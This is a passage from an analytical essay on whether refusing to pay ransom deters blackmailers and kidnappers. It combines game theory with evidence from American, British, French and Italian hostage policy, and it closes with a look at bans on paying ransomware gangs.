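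The theory doesn't carry over directly either. Suppose the blackmailer and his target can each try to bind themselves before learning what the other has done, and each attempt is free and succeeds 80% of the time. If his attempt fails, he won't publish and she needn't pay. If his succeeds and she has either failed or not tried, she pays.

| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | Blackmailer doesn't try | Blackmailer tries |
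|---|---|---|
| Target doesn't try | 0, 0 | −8, 16 |
| Target tries | 0, 0 | −65.6, 2.6 |

The blackmailer does better by trying to commit himself, whatever the target does. The target can work this out, and she then does better by not trying to commit herself. The assumptions that led to conflict 64% of the time in bargaining over a pie now lead to none, and the blackmailer gets his money whenever his commitment holds.

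The two games differ in how much worse a clash is than giving way. A player facing a claim to the whole pie gets nothing by giving way, so she has almost nothing to lose by making the same claim. The target of a threat loses 10 by giving way and 100 in a clash. Her attempt to bind herself can deter the threatener only if it would succeed more than 20 times in 21, the same threshold as before.

Her unreliable device is useless if they act at the same time, but she would do far better if he could see whether her attempt had worked before he made his own. He would leave her alone in the 80% of cases where it had. In the rest he would try to bind himself, and she would pay if he succeeded, so her average loss would be 1.6. The responders in Jena who committed alone had this advantage because the experimenters made sure that the proposer saw their commitment before he acted.

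## What refusing to pay ransom has done

A government that publicly promises never to pay for hostages is making the same commitment as a blackmail target who refuses to pay, and making it before any kidnapper has acted. If kidnappers want money and believe the promise, they should take fewer of that government's citizens. The policy looks like a failure, at least for the hostages, if kidnappers take just as many and treat them worse.

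The United States and Britain have the clearest policies against paying ransom. Several continental European governments have reportedly paid, though they deny it. Researchers have compared the two groups, and others have studied Italy, where a 1991 law was meant to stop families from paying.

### What the American policy covers

In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about giving in to such blackmail, he answered that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The kidnappers heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since the 1970s, describes how this answer became general policy without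 anyone first comparing the alternatives. Until then, officials had mainly wanted to keep host governments responsible for protecting foreign diplomats. Deterrence became the usual justification later.

The promise binds only the federal government. Families and employers may pay, and other governments may release prisoners to get Americans back, sometimes with American encouragement. A gang that wants money from an oil company therefore has no reason to be deterred by the president's promise. The Global Terrorism Database, a university collection of reported attacks, lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. The kidnappers are unknown in 118 of these cases, and Jenkins thinks most were criminals seeking money.

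### Who gets taken

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the policy institute New America, used public sources to count 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Of these, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. The United States and Britain, which refuse to pay ransom, ranked first and fourth, and the report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

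These are totals rather than rates, so if more Americans than Italians work in dangerous places, kidnappers could be avoiding Americans and still end up with more of them. A single incident can also change the ranking, as when one group seized 22 Italians in Niger. To test deterrence properly, researchers would need to know how many people of each nationality were within reach of kidnappers, and nobody has good figures for that.

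A more basic problem with comparing nationalities is that kidnappers often don't know who their target is. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from the military academy at West Point, which concluded that kidnappers mostly seize whoever happens to be within reach. Criminal gangs sometimes take anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. The theory, however, assumes that a threatener predicts how a particular target will respond.

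Such a kidnapper can respond only to the average ransom that foreigners bring. Suppose one hostage in five comes from a country that never pays, and the rest would all bring the same ransom. Refusal then cuts the average ransom by a fifth, which makes kidnapping less attractive and protects French aid workers as much as American ones. The counts by nationality would look equal even though the policy was working. So New America's figures are good evidence against the idea that kidnappers target citizens of paying countries, but weak evidence about whether refusal reduces kidnapping overall. They also suggest that each government would do best to pay for its own citizens while the others refuse.

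### What happens to the hostages

The differences in outcome are much larger. New America found that 43% of American hostages had died, were still captive or had never been accounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Captors murdered 90 of the 1,185 hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria but none of the four Americans.

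Ransom policy probably explains some of this, but jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, whose government was bombing them. The West Point study found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of theirs. Britain's policy was the same in both cases, so the outcome depends heavily on who the kidnappers are and what they want.

Rescue attempts complicate the comparison further. According to PBS, New America's lead author, Christopher Mellon, said that the Western countries that make concessions lack the military capacity to launch rescues. In New America's data, the hostage died in 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists.

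France comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. After a failed raid in 2010, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in the data came after that raid. But at least five of those twelve died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for actual or threatened raids, so the figures can't separate the effect of paying less from the effect of raiding more. France also still paid some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

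### Whether payments bring more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) make the strongest statistical case for refusing in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared groups of countries by how often kidnappers who took their citizens won concessions, counting concessions from anyone, not just the hostage's own government.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
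|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the countries thought to pay. Afterwards they still got something for about one American in ten. In the game with the photographs, the blackmailer gains 20 from a payment and loses only 1 from a refusal, so a target who gave in one time in ten would still attract threats. Kidnappers must need a better chance of success than the blackmailer does, because holding a hostage for months is far more expensive than writing a letter, but their chance with Americans was still well above zero.

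Brandt and colleagues estimated how kidnappers' successes affected later kidnappings, using a model in which the number of kidnappings varies randomly around an underlying rate that can shift at dates estimated from the data. For 2001–2013, they estimated that successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978, the range was 26% to 57%. Earlier, in *Hostage taking* (2009), Brandt and Sandler had also found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than anything else they examined.

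This is better evidence than a count of nationalities, because it follows what happens after concessions. But governments don't make concessions at random. A kidnapping group that is growing stronger will probably take more hostages and also win more of its negotiations, even if the ransoms don't cause the growth. Jenkins points out that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find. Eight of the ten countries thought to pay also belong to the European Union, so similar estimates for the two groups are weaker confirmation than they seem.

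In 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners to recover the American ambassador, and it later freed 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, but this seems to have shifted kidnappings to other victims instead of preventing them. Guerrillas there turned to business executives, and their demands on companies rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By comparison, Uruguay's guerrillas needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million.

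If the highest estimate is right, concessions would have led to 87% more kidnappings of Americans, or 187 for every 100 under the present policy. On New America's figures, 43 of the 100 would be dead, captive or missing, compared with about 36 of the 187 if they fared like the average Western hostage. Refusing concessions would have to cut kidnappings by more than 56% to leave fewer Americans dead, captive or missing, and the estimate implies a cut of about 47%.

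This calculation is rough, and it is not an argument for paying. Ransoms would not remove the part of the danger to Americans that comes from hatred of their country. Paying would also mean that more people were held captive. Ransoms also buy weapons, and the victims of those weapons are not counted in hostage data. Jenkins thinks the funding of weapons could justify refusing to pay even if refusal deterred no kidnappers. But the calculation does show that refusal can reduce kidnappings considerably and still leave more hostages dead or missing.

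### Italy freezes the family's money

The Italian government's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), which parliament made permanent that March, went further than a promise by requiring judges to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives living with them. According to an Italian Senate paper, some magistrates had already done this on their own authority, and freezing the assets of relatives who lived elsewhere remained optional. Schelling had suggested that a person might escape extortion by having his assets legally impounded, and the decree imposed a similar measure on every victim's family.

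Kidnapping for ransom did largely disappear in Italy, but most of the fall came years before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 cases between 1968 and 2012. The average fell from about 46 a year in 1974–1984 to about ten a year in 1985–1994, and there were very few cases after that.

Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation. They think families very likely kept paying, sometimes with covert help from the state. Meanwhile, the drug trade had become more attractive, convicted kidnappers had lost prison privileges, and the security forces had killed an entire gang before a planned abduction at Luino. Television had also turned each case into a political embarrassment. These changes came so close together that yearly totals can't show how much each mattered.

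One of their cases shows that paying does not always get the hostage back. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988 and collected a billion lire, roughly a million euros in today's money, from his family that summer. They called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate froze the family's accounts, and officers later ambushed the kidnappers at a staged payment. Casella freed himself after 743 days. The blackmail game leaves out the risk of further demands, because it ends once the target pays 10. A real target has to consider that the blackmailer may demand another 10.

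Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010. They found no clear effect of the law on how long kidnappings lasted until they allowed for a long-term trend towards longer captivity. With that trend included, kidnappings after the law were about three times as likely to end on any given day. They suggest that the law led some kidnappers to take what they could within a few days, before anyone froze the money, and others to hold their victims for about 200 days while the family struggled to raise it.

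The idea is sensible, but only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings happened after the law. The paper says quick kidnappings became more common, but the effect it reports as evidence is zero to 47 decimal places. The sample also leaves out victims who died, so it would miss any deaths that the law caused. Families who wanted to keep access to their money had a new reason not to report a kidnapping, which could make the crime look rarer than it was.

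Other changes in the law did affect deaths. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (2015), Detotto, McCannon and Vannini found that killings of hostages became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because killing a hostage then added less to the punishment. Killings declined after Italy also raised the penalty for killing a hostage. A later encyclopedia-style chapter, *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), is more favourable to restricting payment and says that it makes kidnapping less frequent, though possibly with more deaths. That may well be true, but the Italian totals don't establish it.

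### Secret payments and broken promises

In January 1971 the Tupamaros, Uruguay's urban guerrillas, kidnapped the British ambassador. They released him eight months later although the government had freed no prisoners, and the case seemed to show that refusal had worked. In 2002 a newspaper reported that someone had secretly paid £42,000, with the president of Chile as go-between.

If the report is right, the kidnappers received a ransom that the public believed had been refused. A commitment deters only people who can see it, and in a secret deal the kidnappers, whose belief in the refusal matters most, know it is false. Secrecy also distorts the data, because researchers will record the case as a refusal and count any later kidnappings as evidence that refusing doesn't work.

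Even someone who refuses to pay a ransom cannot easily prove that no payment was made. Jenkins reports that some terrorists believed rescues and escapes were disguised deals. When a Syrian jihadist group released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014, everyone involved denied paying, but Qatar had negotiated the release and had reportedly brokered ransoms for Europeans. The students in the Jena experiment did not have this problem, because the proposer saw the responder's commitment on a screen.

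Governments also break the promise when they care enough about particular hostages. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping that Iran would get Americans released in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some of them, one at a time, and took others to replace them. This is Kavka's problem in practice, because a president who had good reason to announce a policy of refusal has good reason to abandon it once he knows who the hostages are. Putting the policy into law makes it harder to abandon, but not impossible. A later bill in the Italian Senate, for example, proposed to let judges decide case by case again whether to freeze assets.

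### Kidnappers who gain from a refusal

Refusal deters a blackmailer because he loses something when his threat fails, but terrorists may gain from a kidnapping even if nobody pays. They get publicity, and they can use hostages as shields against bombing or frighten away foreign companies and aid workers. Some make demands that they know a government will reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. A group that holds hostages of several nationalities may kill an American to make its threats against the others more convincing. For a group like this, a firm American refusal does not make an American hostage less useful, and may make one more useful.

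Such kidnappers resemble the blackmailers who threaten everyone regardless, and refusing to pay does nothing to discourage them. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations has reduced kidnapping more than anything else. Within the United States, families routinely paid ransoms and the authorities didn't interfere. The FBI used the negotiations to find the kidnappers, and once it was catching nearly all of them, professional criminals gave up kidnapping. As in the blackmail game, a heavier loss for the threatener protected people even though many would have paid.

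Killing terrorists may not deter every kind of kidnapper. Brandt and colleagues found that it generally didn't reduce later kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists in their data. Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina did end their kidnappings by crushing the guerrillas, but they used torture, death squads or mass arrests to do it.

### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

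Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws forbidding state agencies and local governments to pay. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a wider ban that would cover all public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure. Other British victims would have to tell the government before they paid.

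A law like this deals with one of the target's problems, because it is public and an official who panics can't simply set it aside. It can still fail if gangs break in wherever they find a weakness and learn only later that they have hit a county office. By then they have done most of the work, and sending a demand takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of payment makes it worth sending. The county may also have a contractor or insurer who could pay quietly, much as friends of Italian families did. If a gang can sell the copied files or publish them to frighten its next victim, it gains something even when the county refuses to pay.

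A ban that covers only public bodies could also repeat what happened in Argentina, with gangs moving on to private companies. Attacks on public bodies would then fall and the ban would look successful, even if total attacks stayed the same. A fair test would have to count attacks on both groups, including those where the victim paid and told nobody.

Good backups avoid some of these difficulties by reducing the loss from refusing. If the woman with the photographs stood to lose 8 instead of 100 by refusing, she would rather refuse than pay 10, and she would not need a commitment to convince a blackmailer of that. A county that can restore its files within a day is in much the same position. But backups don't help with files that a gang has already copied, so for those the county still depends on the gang knowing about the ban and believing it.
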